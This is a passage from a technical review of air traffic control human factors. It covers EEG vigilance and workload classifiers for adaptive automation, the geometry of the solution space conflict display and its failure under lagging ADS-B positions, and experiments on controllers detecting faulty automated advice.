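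The two accounts of the experiment differ on performance. Di Flumeri and colleagues write that they could not measure it because fully automated traffic requires no actions, although their abstract says that performance measures confirmed the results. Berberian and colleagues measured it as the share of time without a loss of separation. They had designed each scenario to contain one such loss, to see whether controllers would prevent it. The adaptive system did not improve performance. The difference favoured fixed automation and was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.050).

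Berberian and colleagues advise discarding this result. Some controllers felt that aircraft were ignoring their instructions, although the recorded data showed that the simulator had carried them out, and these controllers may have stopped trying. Low automation also left controllers with conflicts that the software would otherwise have solved. The result is therefore not fair grounds for concluding that the system made controllers worse, but without it there is no evidence that the system made them better.

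The questionnaires showed no significant differences. Average rated workload rose from 38 to 43 with the adaptive system, and controllers reported slightly less mind-wandering. Di Flumeri and colleagues write that controllers found it easier to perform well. In the project report, controllers' median rating of their own performance improved but the mean got worse, so this claim depends on the choice of average.

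### What the vigilance score was checked against

A vigilance score needs an independent check, such as reaction time. Sebastiani and colleagues used this check in a laboratory study of 13 students, who pressed a key whenever a red circle appeared. Each student did the ten-minute task twice. Reactions were slower in the ninth minute than in the first, so the researchers used the first minute to represent high vigilance and the ninth to represent low vigilance. They trained a classifier on one run and tested it on the other.

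The score fell as reactions slowed, with a correlation of −0.24. Squaring this gives

$$(-0.24)^2 \approx 0.06,$$

so the score accounted for about 6% of the variation in a student's reaction times from minute to minute. That is a real relationship, but much too loose to tell a supervisor that a particular controller is about to react slowly.

The researchers then analysed the MINIMA recordings from ten of the controllers. Accuracy reached 84%, and dropped by between 4% and 17% when they used only two electrodes. This check was weaker than the one in the laboratory, because the controllers had no red circles to react to and the researchers labelled the data by time, as vigilant at the beginning of the session and not vigilant at the end. Anything else that changes over the session, such as drying electrode gel or a stiff neck, could help a classifier tell the two apart. The accuracy figure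 is also the maximum over all possible thresholds, whereas a working system has to fix its threshold in advance.

The direction of the brain changes is also puzzling. In preliminary MINIMA trials with five controllers, frontal theta fell and frontal beta rose as the session went on. Sebastiani and colleagues also found more frontal beta when vigilance was low. The usual finding is the reverse. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026), a review of 34 studies, reports that theta and alpha rise as vigilance declines, while beta accompanies alertness. Only alpha changes consistently across these sources. A classifier trained separately on each person will still work, since it uses whatever distinguishes early from late in the session, but these inconsistencies make it harder to believe that it is detecting vigilance.

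### Giving work back or taking it away

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, built a system for the opposite problem, high workload. When the EEG indicated it, the software gave the controller more automated support. The system used the same family of classifier, with frontal theta and parietal alpha as inputs. Aich and colleagues give its accuracy in calibration as 75% with 12 participants.

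The two systems are designed to address different problems. MINIMA addresses the danger of a controller having too little to do. Its design assumes that such a controller has spare capacity and will regain an understanding of the traffic by handling it again. The design is weakest at the moment of transfer, when the system gives a larger sector and more decisions to a controller it has just classified as inattentive. If a conflict is developing at that moment, the controller has to work out the traffic picture and solve the conflict at the same time.

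Aricò and colleagues treat overload as the danger. Their design relies on the controller being able to hand over some tasks without losing track of the traffic, and on the software being dependable when traffic is most demanding. If the software is wrong then, the controller has little time to check its output.

A control centre would probably want protection against both overload and drowsiness, so it would need to tell them apart. Theta alone is not enough, because both effort and drowsiness can raise it. A system that mistook drowsiness for overload would take work away from a controller who was already falling asleep, while the opposite mistake would add work for one who already had too much. Aich and colleagues conclude that current monitoring systems do not reliably distinguish underloaded controllers from overloaded ones.

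### Accuracy on people the classifier has not seen

In twenty of the studies that Aich and colleagues reviewed, researchers built models to classify or predict vigilance, workload, fatigue or similar states. Reported accuracies run from 64% to 100% and seem to depend at least as much on how the researchers tested the model as on how good it was. The 64% comes from a study that tested its model on people and a task absent from the training data, while the figures near 100% come from a study that trained and tested on the same people.

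A classifier trained on a controller's data can use EEG features peculiar to that person. Testing on the same person is legitimate for a system like MINIMA, which calibrates itself to each user, provided that the test data come from a later session. Even for such a system, a test on data from the same session is easier than use the following week, when the cap sits in a slightly different position.

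The problem is worse when researchers cut a recording into short pieces and divide these at random. Shao, Li and Sun (2024), in *Air Traffic Controller Workload Detection Based on EEG Signals*, did this with recordings from 16 controllers, using 70% for training and 15% each for testing and validation. A test piece could therefore come from seconds before or after a training piece. Each level of workload filled its own half-hour scene, so a classifier that recognised the scene from slow drift in the signal would appear to recognise the workload. The scenes also came in a fixed order, which the researchers chose in a preliminary experiment because it made the EEG data easiest to tell apart.

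Even so, several of their results are close to what guessing would achieve. The study used five scenes, one of them rest. In one analysis, three of the five counted as medium or high workload, so if each scene supplied the same amount of data, a program that always answered "medium or high" would be right 60% of the time. Five ratios of EEG rhythms, including the new gamma-to-beta ratio, all scored 60%. In a four-way classification, two of the five scenes counted as high workload, so always answering "high" would be right 40% of the time, and these ratios scored between 41% and 43%. The best result from a single electrode, using the summed power of four rhythms, was 57.5%, which is better than guessing.

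Aich and colleagues set four conditions for using such a system in a control room. Researchers must test it on new people from the controller population and on real shifts, report how many lapses it catches and how many false alarms it raises, and specify what happens after a detection. No study met all four. Only MINIMA and the system from Aricò and colleagues changed the automation automatically, and both met just the last condition.

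The missing false-alarm rates matter because lapses should be uncommon. Suppose a controller is inattentive in 10% of five-minute periods and the classifier is right 82% of the time in either state, the accuracy MINIMA reached in its preliminary trials. Out of 1,000 periods, the classifier would correctly detect 82 lapses and wrongly report 162. About two-thirds of the interventions would disturb a controller who was paying attention.

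Set-up time is also an obstacle. Aich and colleagues write that control rooms cannot accommodate a set-up longer than a few minutes, but MINIMA's calibration alone takes 15 minutes. Gel-free electrodes would be quicker to fit, but their signal is noisier, particularly in the theta band, and none of the reviewed studies used them with controllers.

### Fast brain rhythms or tense muscles?

Some researchers have recently tried to measure workload from gamma rhythms, which are faster than about 30 cycles per second. Shao and colleagues note that researchers long filtered these out as noise. They kept frequencies up to 100 cycles per second and compared 14 pairs of indicators, with gamma included in only one indicator of each pair. The versions with gamma scored higher (p = 0.017). However, the scores were accuracies rescaled so that the worst indicator received 0 and the best 1, which can make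 a gap of a few percentage points look large.

Researchers had a good reason to filter out gamma: muscles of the jaw, forehead, scalp and neck produce electrical activity from about 20 cycles per second upwards, and at the scalp this is often stronger than gamma from the brain. A controller with 30 aircraft talks more, and probably clenches the jaw more, than one with six. Gamma power would then rise with workload, and a classifier could use it to estimate workload, even if no brain rhythm had changed.

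Shao and colleagues removed suspected artefacts first by splitting the recording into separate sources, and then by visual inspection. This helps, but weak, continuous muscle tension is difficult to remove completely. With separate electrodes on the jaw and neck, the researchers could better check whether gamma still followed workload when muscle tension stayed the same.

Muscle activity might also explain the odd vigilance results. MINIMA filtered out frequencies above 30 Hz, but its beta band still overlapped the range where muscles interfere. If people frown or stiffen as a dull session goes on, frontal beta and gamma will rise while vigilance falls. Sebastiani and colleagues found this pattern in beta and gamma. The muscle explanation is speculative, though they do warn of a high risk of noise in their simulator recordings.

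The source of the signal might not matter for a purely practical alarm, since a tense jaw could be a useful sign of stress, but it matters a great deal for a system meant to detect whether someone is thinking about the traffic.

### Did anyone plant a fault?

MINIMA came close to realism, with one planned loss of separation per scenario. Berberian and colleagues explain that more conflicts would have made the automation look unreliable and could have changed the behaviour they wanted to study. However, so few events provide very little data. If 7 of 14 controllers caught a single fault under fixed automation and 10 caught it under adaptive automation, chance could easily produce that difference of three people.

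A more recent experiment did include deliberate malfunctions. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026) describes 20 professional controllers in a Toulouse simulator, 17 of whom supplied usable data. They worked for eight minutes with advanced automation, eight without it, and eight with automation that malfunctioned. In the last phase, a tool meant to solve conflicts by adjusting speeds marked aircraft as handled without solving the conflict, and another tool displayed conflicts that made no sense.

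The controllers' self-ratings, an expert's ratings of them, and a measure built from five EEG indicators all showed no significant difference between the phases. The researchers suggest that controllers try to do their best whatever the situation. Many controllers may also have noticed the malfunctions and coped, or many may never have noticed them. The experiment did not record who detected a fault or what they thought was wrong, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

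Its performance measure could not do so either. It divided the expert's rating by the controller's own rating, then by the time the controller took to answer a pop-up question. If the expert rated two controllers 4 and they answered equally fast, the one who rated themselves 2 would score twice as high as the one who rated themselves 4. The EEG measure correlated with this index (0.5), but that is little evidence of how well controllers catch faults.

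Studies have therefore not shown that better vigilance improves fault detection. It plausibly helps when the software fails to report a conflict, because an attentive controller is more likely to be scanning the traffic. The benefit is less obvious for wrong advice, since in Strickland and colleagues' experiments, people looking straight at two aircraft still made more errors when the advice was wrong. A fully alert controller may likewise believe a mark that wrongly shows a conflict as handled.

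## The solution space diagram: an ecological display of safe headings and speeds

Even alert controllers need something to check a computer's advice against. An advisory gives the result of a calculation and the aircraft labels give raw data, but the controller has to work out whether the advice follows from the data. Ecological interface design tries to show the relations between them on the screen. The solution space diagram, one such display, plots the headings and speeds that would bring an aircraft into conflict with its neighbours, so the controller can see whether a proposed turn leads somewhere safe. However, software computes the diagram from sensor data, so a wrong position report can make a collision course look clear.

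### Designing for events that nobody foresaw

Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) developed the approach in *Ecological Interface Design* for power stations and other process plants. Their main concern was events that neither operators nor designers had foreseen. Training covers familiar events, and designers can write procedures for rare ones they anticipate, but operators have to improvise when an event is unforeseen. Rasmussen's laboratory in Denmark had reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents, and concluded that the errors behind them arose when people faced such situations.

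Designers cannot list the information that an unforeseen event will require. Vicente and Rasmussen therefore proposed displaying a system's constraints, the relations that hold as long as it works properly. If water flows into a tank at 10 litres per second and out at 6, the contents should grow by 4 litres per second. If they grow by only 1, something is wrong, even though each reading looks ordinary by itself. An operator can detect this fault without a list of possible faults if the display shows all three readings and makes the relation between them easy to see. Diagnosing it takes more information, because either a leak of 3 litres per second or an inflow meter that reads 3 too high would explain the numbers.

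The approach has one design principle for each of Rasmussen's three levels of behaviour. For skill-based work, operators should be able to act directly on objects on the screen, for example by dragging them. For rule-based work, each visual cue should correspond to one constraint and always mean the same thing. Vicente and Rasmussen illustrate the danger of cues whose meaning changes with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators judged the amount of cooling water by the level in one vessel. This normally worked, but they kept relying on the level after steam formed in the cooling circuit and made it an invalid guide. For knowledge-based work, the display should show the whole structure of constraints so that operators can reason about it without holding it in their heads.

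The word "ecological" refers to the surroundings in which people act. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, trace the term to the psychologist James Gibson, who studied how animals and people use what they see to control their movements. Designers who follow this approach analyse the work, such as the physics of aircraft motion, before they consider any particular task or procedure.

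### Five levels of description

The analysis uses Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, which describes a system at several levels, from its purpose down to the location of its parts. The air traffic examples below adapt a hierarchy that van Paassen and colleagues give for pilots who keep their own separation.

| Level | What it describes | Air traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Safe separation and efficient flights |
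| Abstract function | The laws and principles that govern success | How aircraft move over the ground and relative to each other |
| Generalised function | The processes that put those principles to work | Manoeuvring, following a route, obstructing another flight |
| Physical function | The components and what they can do | An aircraft's wings, engines and speed range |
| Physical form | Where the components are and what they look like | The current position of each aircraft |

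Means-ends links connect the levels. Moving up a link answers "why?" and moving down answers "how?". If software proposes a right turn, a controller who asks why may find that the turn changes how the aircraft moves relative to a neighbour, which preserves separation. Asking how leads down to the manoeuvre, the speed and bank angle that this aircraft can fly, and the positions used in the calculation. A controller who doubts the advice needs the downward links most, because a false position is at the bottom of the hierarchy and its effects appear further up.

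These links also narrow a search. In Vicente and Rasmussen's example, a television repairer decides that the power supply is faulty and then inspects only its components. They cite studies in which researchers mapped the reasoning of repairers, chess players, programmers and nuclear plant operators onto such a hierarchy. This is modest support, because the researchers did the mapping and a flexible scheme can fit many lines of reasoning.

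### Building the diagram for two aircraft

Van Paassen and colleagues' solution space diagram shows the constraint that any solution must satisfy. They contrast it with tools that calculate how close two aircraft will come and pass the result to another algorithm, which works out a solution. The pilot or controller receives that solution but not the reasons for it.

As an invented example, a jet, A, is flying at 450 knots on a heading of about 037 degrees. A turboprop, B, is 20 nautical miles due north of it at the same level, flying east at 270 knots. Without wind, A's velocity consists of 270 knots towards the east and 360 towards the north. Subtracting B's velocity gives A's velocity relative to B:

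$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{rel}}=\mathbf{v}_A-\mathbf{v}_B=(270,\,360)-(270,\,0)=(0,\,360).$$

Seen from B, the jet is approaching from due south at 360 knots. It will cover the 20 miles in 3 minutes and 20 seconds, and the two aircraft will collide.

A relative velocity does not have to point exactly at B to be unsafe, since it only has to lead inside the 5-mile circle around B. Two lines from A that just touch this circle form a cone, and every relative velocity between them leads to a loss of separation if neither aircraft changes course or speed. Each line meets the circle at a right angle to its radius, so at distance $d$ the angle between the middle of the cone and either edge is

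$$\alpha=\arcsin\frac{5}{d}.$$

This half-angle is 30 degrees at 10 miles, 14.5 degrees at 20 miles and 7.2 degrees at 40 miles, so a nearby aircraft rules out many more directions than a distant one.

Controllers do not give instructions in relative velocities, however. They tell A to fly a certain heading and speed. The software therefore adds B's velocity back to every point in the cone, which moves its tip from zero to 270 knots east without changing its shape or direction. Van Paassen and colleagues describe this shift as the breakthrough in their design. The resulting triangle is the conflict zone, and it can share a diagram with A's actual velocity. A velocity with components $v_E$ to the east and $v_N$ to the north lies in the zone if

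$$|v_E-270|<v_N\tan 14.5^\circ.$$

At 450 knots, every heading from 021 to 050 is unsafe. If an advisory were to turn A ten degrees to the right, the controller could see at once that the turn was too small, because the new heading of 047 would still be inside the unsafe zone.

The last step is to remove speeds that the aircraft cannot fly. The software draws one circle for the minimum speed and another for the maximum, and keeps only the ring between them. On its present heading, A would have to slow to below 335 knots or speed up to above 686 to leave the conflict zone. If it can fly only between 400 and 480 knots, changing speed alone will not resolve the conflict. At its present speed, it has to turn at least 13 degrees right or 16 degrees left.

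The software repeats the calculation for each additional neighbouring aircraft and draws all the conflict zones on the same ring. The clear parts of the ring are the solution space. The diagram does not rank them, so a controller can choose the smallest turn, the shortest route or a wider margin.

The diagram's geometry has precedents in robotics, where researchers had already developed similar "velocity obstacles", and in the Battenberg course indicator, a mechanical instrument from 1892 for manoeuvring warships relative to each other. An ecological display for controllers has been in service at the Maastricht centre since March 2024.

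### What the clear areas leave out

The basic diagram assumes that aircraft fly straight and turn instantly. At 450 knots and a bank of 30 degrees, A needs about nine seconds to turn 13 degrees, during which it gets almost a mile closer to B. A heading at the edge of the zone would then leave too little separation. Van Paassen and colleagues allowed for the turning time in later versions of their display for pilots.

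The cone also has no time limit, so it includes conflicts two minutes away as well as those twenty minutes away, unless the software leaves out distant ones. Van Paassen and colleagues mention five minutes to the closest point of approach as a common limit. A two-dimensional diagram of heading and speed cannot show the option of climbing, and it shows storms only if the designer adds them.

Omissions from a display can mislead even knowledgeable users. Vicente and Rasmussen cite experiments in which people estimated the likelihood of different faults from a diagram. When the diagram left out some possible causes, people, including technical experts, tended to ignore those causes. In another study, people with a deliberately incomplete diagram of a management decision performed worse than people with no diagram. A clear area in the solution space means only that the constraints the designer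 included do not rule out that heading and speed, but a controller could easily assume that no other constraint rules them out either.

### A neighbour in the wrong place

Ground radar supplies the aircraft positions on the controller's screen, but the solution space diagram also needs data such as each aircraft's speed range and current velocity. These can come from ADS-B, a system through which aircraft broadcast their position and other data. If the software uses radar positions for the traffic picture and ADS-B positions for the conflict zones, the two parts of the screen can be inconsistent.

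Some field studies have found ADS-B accurate enough to separate aircraft, while others have found offsets of up to 7.5 miles from the radar position, a distance an aircraft at 450 knots covers in one minute. Congested radio frequencies, delayed messages and missed updates tend to make the reported position lag behind the real one.

Suppose that B's reported position lags by this much. B is flying east, at right angles to the line from A, so the software places it 7.5 miles west of where it really is. From A, the false position differs in bearing from the true one by

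$$\arctan\frac{7.5}{20}=20.6^\circ.$$

The false position is also slightly further away, at $\sqrt{20^2+7.5^2}=21.4$ miles, so the half-angle of the cone is $\arcsin(5/21.4)=13.5$ degrees. The software therefore draws a cone of nearly the right width in the wrong direction. A relative velocity aimed straight at the real B lies 7 degrees outside this cone.

| Position of B used in the calculation | Headings inside the conflict zone at 450 knots |
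|---|---|
| True position | 021 to 050 |
| ADS-B position, 7.5 miles behind | 356 to 030 |

A's present heading of 037 now appears safe, although it leads to a collision. A turn to 031, just outside the drawn zone, would take A within 2 miles of B. The diagram also rules out headings between 356 and 021 that would preserve separation.

Software that used the same ADS-B data to generate advice would make the same mistake. It might miss the conflict, or propose 037 as the solution to some other conflict. The proposal would agree with the diagram, but this wouldn't show that the advice was safe, because both rely on the same false position. The controller could detect the error from the mismatch between the direction of the conflict zone and B's position on the radar.

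### Why the mismatch is hard to see

The mismatch becomes harder to see with distance. If B is 40 miles away, the same position error turns the cone by only 10.6 degrees, and at 50 miles by 8.5 degrees. The danger does not shrink in the same way. Let $D$ be the distance from A to B's false position. When B crosses at right angles, the error in bearing $\beta$ and the half-angle $\alpha$ of the drawn cone satisfy

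$$\sin\beta=\frac{7.5}{D},\qquad \sin\alpha=\frac{5}{D}.$$

Since 7.5 is greater than 5, the bearing error exceeds the half-angle at every distance. A collision course therefore always lies outside the drawn cone, even when the cone is so far from the neighbouring aircraft's radar position that few people would notice the mismatch. More distance gives the controller more time, and the mismatch becomes more visible as the aircraft converge.

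The shift makes the diagram useful, but it also makes this check harder. Before the shift, the middle of the cone points directly at the neighbour. Afterwards, the cone starts from the tip of the neighbour's velocity vector, so its middle line runs parallel to the line joining the two aircraft and usually passes slightly to one side of the neighbour. Because even a correct zone is usually offset, the user has to judge whether the offset is the right size.

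Other traffic makes a misplaced triangle harder to spot. Ten neighbouring aircraft may produce ten triangles, many of them overlapping, and the user first has to work out which triangle belongs to which aircraft. A misplaced triangle may be partly covered, or may happen to point towards a different aircraft and look as if it belongs to that one. In a stream of aircraft on the same route, the triangles form a regular pattern and an odd one may stand out, but in crossing traffic there is no such pattern.

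The effect of the lag also depends on B's direction of flight. If B is flying straight towards A, the lag puts it on the correct bearing but 27.5 miles away instead of 20. The zone points in the right direction, but its half-angle is 10.5 degrees instead of 14.5. A controller would have to notice that the triangle was too narrow for an aircraft at that distance. A heading along its edge would take A within about 3.6 miles of B.

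A means-ends link connects an aircraft's conflict zone to its radar position, but the user has to infer it from the zone's shape and direction. A designer can make the link explicit by highlighting the aircraft when the user selects its zone. An experiment at Delft tested this as a way to find a position fault that had caused wrong advice.

Software could also compare the radar and ADS-B positions and warn of a large difference, which would probably be more reliable than expecting a busy controller to notice a crooked triangle. The case for showing the links is stronger for faults that nobody has programmed a check for.

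### The worry about precise displays and poor data

Vicente and Rasmussen recognised that noisy or missing sensor data might limit their approach. A sharply drawn triangle looks equally reliable whether the position used to draw it is accurate to a hundred metres or wrong by several miles, so users might trust it when they should not.

*Solution Space Concept for Trajectory-Based Air Traffic Control* (Klomp, 2023) provides some evidence for this worry. Klomp tested displays that showed where a controller could safely move the waypoints of a planned flight. Novices often relied mainly on the display to find a solution and frequently chose one close to the border between safe and unsafe. Experts trusted the display less and mostly used it to check plans they had already made. When Klomp added larger separation buffers and marked inefficient areas, a later group of novices kept margins as robust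 as the experts had.

Buffers work well against small errors, but a buffer large enough to cover a 7.5-mile error would defeat the purpose of the display. The protected circle would have a radius of 12.5 miles, and the half-angle of the cone for an aircraft 20 miles away would grow from 14.5 to 38.7 degrees. The cones of a few nearby aircraft could then fill the whole diagram. Klomp's displays did not show uncertainty in the data, and he recommends making it part of the solution space in future designs.

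### Replies from process control

Researchers in process control have tested ecological displays with faults much more often than researchers in air traffic control have. Vicente and Rasmussen report an early experiment with DURESS, a simulated plant with two water reservoirs. One display showed the component settings and the variables the operator had to keep on target. The other added higher-level information from the abstraction hierarchy. Participants watched the plant for 25 to 30 seconds and then said what state it was in. The plant was working normally, had a single fault, or behaved at random in violation of physics. They had received no training in fault diagnosis and did not know which faults to expect.

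People diagnosed the plant's state better with the fuller display, but mainly if they had expert knowledge of the theory behind it. An ecological display shows relations that its user must understand, so it does not replace expertise. The displays also differed in how much information they contained, so the experiment tested what to include more than how to arrange it. In 1998 Christoffersen and colleagues had students run a later version of the plant and deal with faults, and the results again favoured the ecological display.

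To test the effect of arrangement, Burns (2000) built three ecological displays of a simulated power plant that varied in how closely they connected related items in space and time. One connected them closely only in space, another only in time, and the third in both. The space-only display, which had a low level of integration, gave the fastest fault detection. The display that connected them in both gave the fastest and most accurate diagnosis.

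The difference makes sense if detection requires spotting only one abnormal sign, which may be easier in a simpler view, while diagnosis requires following a chain of causes, which may be easier in an integrated view. Burns's result suggests that one measure is not enough to judge an air traffic control display. A display that helps controllers identify which aircraft's position is wrong may not help them notice sooner that something is wrong.

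Ham and Yoon (2000), in *The Effects of Providing Functionally Abstracted Information in Process Control Tasks*, ran three experiments with a simulated nuclear power plant cooling system. Their five displays used only text and numbers, to separate the effect of the information from that of graphics.

| Experiment | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diagnose faults | Adding basic functions, such as heat transfer, to the component data helped most, and adding only mass and energy balances helped less |
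| 2 | Diagnose faults, with basic functions always on the display | Adding the balances, or grouping items by means-ends links, made no clear difference |
| 3 | Run the plant while compensating for and diagnosing faults | Adding the balances helped, and grouping items by means-ends links helped further |

The balances are two levels above the component data in the hierarchy. Ham and Yoon suggest that people in the first experiment could not easily connect the two because the display skipped the level between them, which supports the case for explicit links. However, the third experiment had both a display with clearer grouping and a harder task than the second, so the experiments cannot show which difference caused the stronger effect. The experiments used faults in valves, pumps, heaters and other plant components but no deliberate sensor faults, so they do not directly address the concern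 about bad data.

The participants also limit how far these results apply to professionals. Ham and Yoon, in *Design of Information Content and Layout for Process Control*, list 12 earlier evaluations of ecological displays. Six used a version of DURESS, and nine had only students as participants.

### When the sensors themselves are poor

Reising and Sanderson (2004) compared an ecological display with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, each with either a full set of instruments or one that was only just adequate. With the full set, people diagnosed failures better on the ecological display. With the smaller set, performance dropped much more on the ecological display than on the conventional one and ended slightly lower, although the difference between the two displays was then not statistically significant.

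The tank example suggests one reason. If the plant measures inflow, outflow and contents separately, a faulty meter upsets the balance between them. If it has no outflow meter, the software can calculate outflow from the other two readings, but the balance will then always appear correct, even when a faulty inflow meter makes the calculated outflow wrong. Showing a constraint therefore helps with sensor faults only if the readings are independent enough to contradict each other. In the air traffic example, the radar position provides the independent reading. A designer who plotted aircraft at their ADS-B positions to make the screen look consistent would remove the only visible sign of the fault.

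St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) report a more encouraging result in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*. They gradually increased the noise in selected sensors of a third version of DURESS. At every noise level, people with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster than people with the other display. They also kept the plant steadier, with fewer and shorter swings around the targets. In an earlier dissertation on the same question, *Sensor Noise and Ecological Interface Design*, St-Cyr (2006) used a comparison display with a separate indicator for each sensor.

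These results show that noise need not cancel the benefits of an ecological display, but they concern controlling the plant, not diagnosing a faulty sensor. Noise also differs from the lag in the aircraft example. A noisy reading jumps around, so an operator can see that it is unreliable, and its errors partly cancel over time. A position that is steadily 7.5 miles behind produces a smooth, stable conflict zone, and the error does not average out.

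The process-control studies therefore partly ease the worry about trust, because they show that people can diagnose faults well with an ecological display when it contains enough independent information and they understand the relations it shows. But the participants in these experiments ran or diagnosed the plant themselves. A controller supervising automated advice also has a proposal on the screen, perhaps with a deadline, and the proposal may come from the same faulty data as the diagram.

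## The Delft experiment on finding a position fault behind wrong advice

Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested whether an explicit link between each conflict zone and its aircraft makes a misplaced zone easier to trace. Participants saw automated advice on the screen and had 30 seconds to reject it. In complex traffic, those with the links more often found the aircraft whose position was wrong. However, they did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice, partly because many participants used the accept and reject buttons mainly to gain control of aircraft.

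The researchers published their analysis in a 2017 article, but an earlier analysis appears in a master's thesis by Bijsterbosch (2015), *Ecological Interface Design: Sensor Failures in Air Traffic Control Decision-Making*. The thesis covers two rounds of runs, and the article covers only one. Both describe sixteen participants and almost the same design, so they probably share data and should not count as two independent results.

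### Four advisories in 195 seconds

The participants were nine master's students, four doctoral students and three professors from the Delft department that developed the solution space diagram. None had worked as a professional controller. All had used the diagram in earlier experiments or courses and knew how the software constructs it. The researchers wanted participants with this experience because someone still learning to read the triangles would be unlikely to notice one in the wrong place.

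Eight participants had the explicit links. When they clicked on a conflict zone, the aircraft causing it lit up on the radar picture, and when they moved the mouse over an aircraft, its conflict zone lit up in the diagram. The other eight had to infer which aircraft caused each zone from the zone's shape and direction. Each participant used only one version, because someone who had used the links might have mistaken their absence for a system failure. All participants could open any aircraft's diagram at any time.

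Each run contained about 11 aircraft, all of the same type and at the same fixed altitude. Aircraft in the simple sector followed organised routes that crossed near the centre, while the crossing points in the complex sector were scattered. According to Bijsterbosch, an average of 72% of an aircraft's diagram was clear in simple traffic and 51% in complex traffic.

The simulation ran at three times normal speed, so 585 seconds of traffic took 195 seconds. Participants had 15 seconds to get used to the traffic before the first of four advisories appeared. Each advisory stayed on the screen for up to 30 seconds, with 15 seconds between advisories and 15 seconds after the last one. Thirty seconds of the run simulated 90 seconds of flight, enough for an aircraft flying at 360 knots to cover 9 nautical miles.

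Some advisories were for resolving a conflict, and others were for directing an aircraft towards its exit point. Participants moved a slider to show how much they agreed with the advice, then pressed "accept" or "reject". If they did nothing, the software would carry out the advice, an arrangement called management by exception. The researchers had scripted all the advisories but told participants that a computer generated them.

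In a fault run, one aircraft's ADS-B position lagged 7.5 miles behind its radar position. Its conflict zone was therefore in the wrong place, which left a false gap in the diagrams of other aircraft. Three of the four advisories pointed into such a gap, so they looked safe on the diagram but would have led to a loss of separation.

| Type of advisory | Run without a fault | Run with a fault |
|---|---|---|
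| Solve a conflict | 2 right | 3 wrong |
| Fly to the exit point | 2 right | 1 right |

Each participant completed one run of each kind in each sector, mixed with three runs that had no advisories. The researchers rotated the sectors between runs to make them harder to recognise.

All six wrong advisories concerned conflicts. A participant who rejected every conflict advisory and accepted every exit advisory would have caught all six without looking at the aircraft, but would also have rejected four good ones. Nobody seems to have done this, but because it was possible, the researchers also needed to know what participants thought was wrong.

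### Who found the misplaced aircraft

The researchers measured diagnosis by asking participants to think aloud. A diagnosis counted only if the participant identified the right aircraft and explained that its reported position lagged behind the radar. Significantly more participants with links diagnosed the fault in complex traffic (p = 0.046), but the difference was not significant in simple traffic.

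The researchers had expected the links to help more in complex traffic, where it is harder to match each triangle to its aircraft by eye.

The article's text gives a test statistic of 4.01 for the complex runs but not the number of people behind it. If each participant either found the fault or did not, a result of 7 out of 8 with links and 3 out of 8 without would give a statistic of 4.00 and the same p-value. So would 5 and 1, but the researchers describe the linked group's success rate as high. With so few people, an exact calculation is safer than the approximation behind the published p-value. If 10 of the 16 participants found the fault and the links made no difference, the chance that at least 7 of the 10 would be in the linked group is

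$$\frac{\binom{8}{7}\binom{8}{3}+\binom{8}{8}\binom{8}{2}}{\binom{16}{10}}=\frac{448+28}{8008}\approx 0.06.$$

Counting equally large differences in the other direction doubles this probability to 0.12. The result of 5 and 1 also gives 0.12. On these reconstructed numbers, the difference is large but could quite easily be due to chance.

Bijsterbosch found stronger evidence with two rounds of runs. Diagnosis was better with links in both simple traffic (p = 0.027) and complex traffic (p = 0.022). A conference paper by Bijsterbosch, Borst and colleagues (2016), *Ecological Interface Design: Sensor Failure Diagnosis in Air Traffic Control*, also reports an improvement, especially in complex traffic. All three accounts associate the links with better diagnosis, but whether the links help in simple traffic depends on the analysis.

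The comments also suggest that the links helped with diagnosis more than detection. According to Bijsterbosch, both groups could tell that something was wrong, but the group with links was better at identifying the aircraft. This would fit Burns's power-plant experiment, in which the display that best helped people diagnose faults was not the one on which they detected them fastest.

Some participants noticed a mismatch but explained it wrongly. They thought the aircraft's reported position was off to one side of its track, which would make its conflict zone too wide or too narrow. If so, the advice would be safe but leave an unnecessarily large or small margin. They accepted the advice and then adjusted the turn to make it more efficient. Because the aircraft was miles ahead of its reported position, they soon had to intervene again.

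### Slower answers and more open diagrams

In simple traffic with a fault, the links made people slower and led them to open more diagrams, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

| Measure | Difference with links | Difference with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | Not significant | Not significant |
| Wrong advice rejected | More, but not significant | Does not apply |
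| Agreement with the advice | No overall difference, but generally lower in simple traffic | Lower (p = 0.019) |
| Time to answer | Longer in simple traffic with a fault (p = 0.046) | No separate effect established |
| Diagrams opened | More in simple traffic with a fault (p = 0.035) | No clear difference between pairs of conditions |
| Rated workload | No significant difference | Higher |
| Manual instructions | 167 against 182, not significant | No test in the article |

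The agreement ratings varied widely between participants, especially without links, so they are weak evidence of how well participants judged the advice. But the lower ratings in the fault runs suggest that at least some participants doubted advice they later accepted.

Opening more diagrams takes time, so the extra inspections probably explain the longer response times. In simple traffic, the links therefore slowed responses without significantly improving diagnosis. A delay of a few seconds might matter more to a controller with several aircraft waiting than to one with a single doubtful advisory.

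The links did not prevent the extra workload that came with a fault. Average workload was fairly low throughout by design, because the researchers wanted to see how people diagnose faults when they have little to do. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about someone who is already overloaded when the fault appears.

The links may also have helped less because of how participants used them. The quickest method was to click on the conflict zones next to the proposed heading, which narrowed the search to one or a few aircraft, and then move the mouse over those aircraft to match each to its zone. The researchers did not teach this method because they wanted to see what people would do unprompted, and only three of the eight participants discovered it. Most moved the mouse from aircraft to aircraft, which takes longer when the traffic is scattered.

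Two of those three were also the people in the linked group who rejected almost all the wrong advice. That may mean the method works, or that careful people were more likely both to find the method and to reject bad advice. Bijsterbosch also mentions a practical obstacle to clicking. If a participant already had one diagram open when an advisory opened a second, clicking still worked only on the first, so they had to select the new aircraft before they could trace its conflict zones.

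### Why finding the fault did not lead to rejection

The thesis lists how many wrong advisories each group accepted, which also gives the number they rejected. The totals correspond to one round.

| Wrong advice rejected | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Simple traffic | 7 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Complex traffic | 3 of 24 | 8 of 24 |

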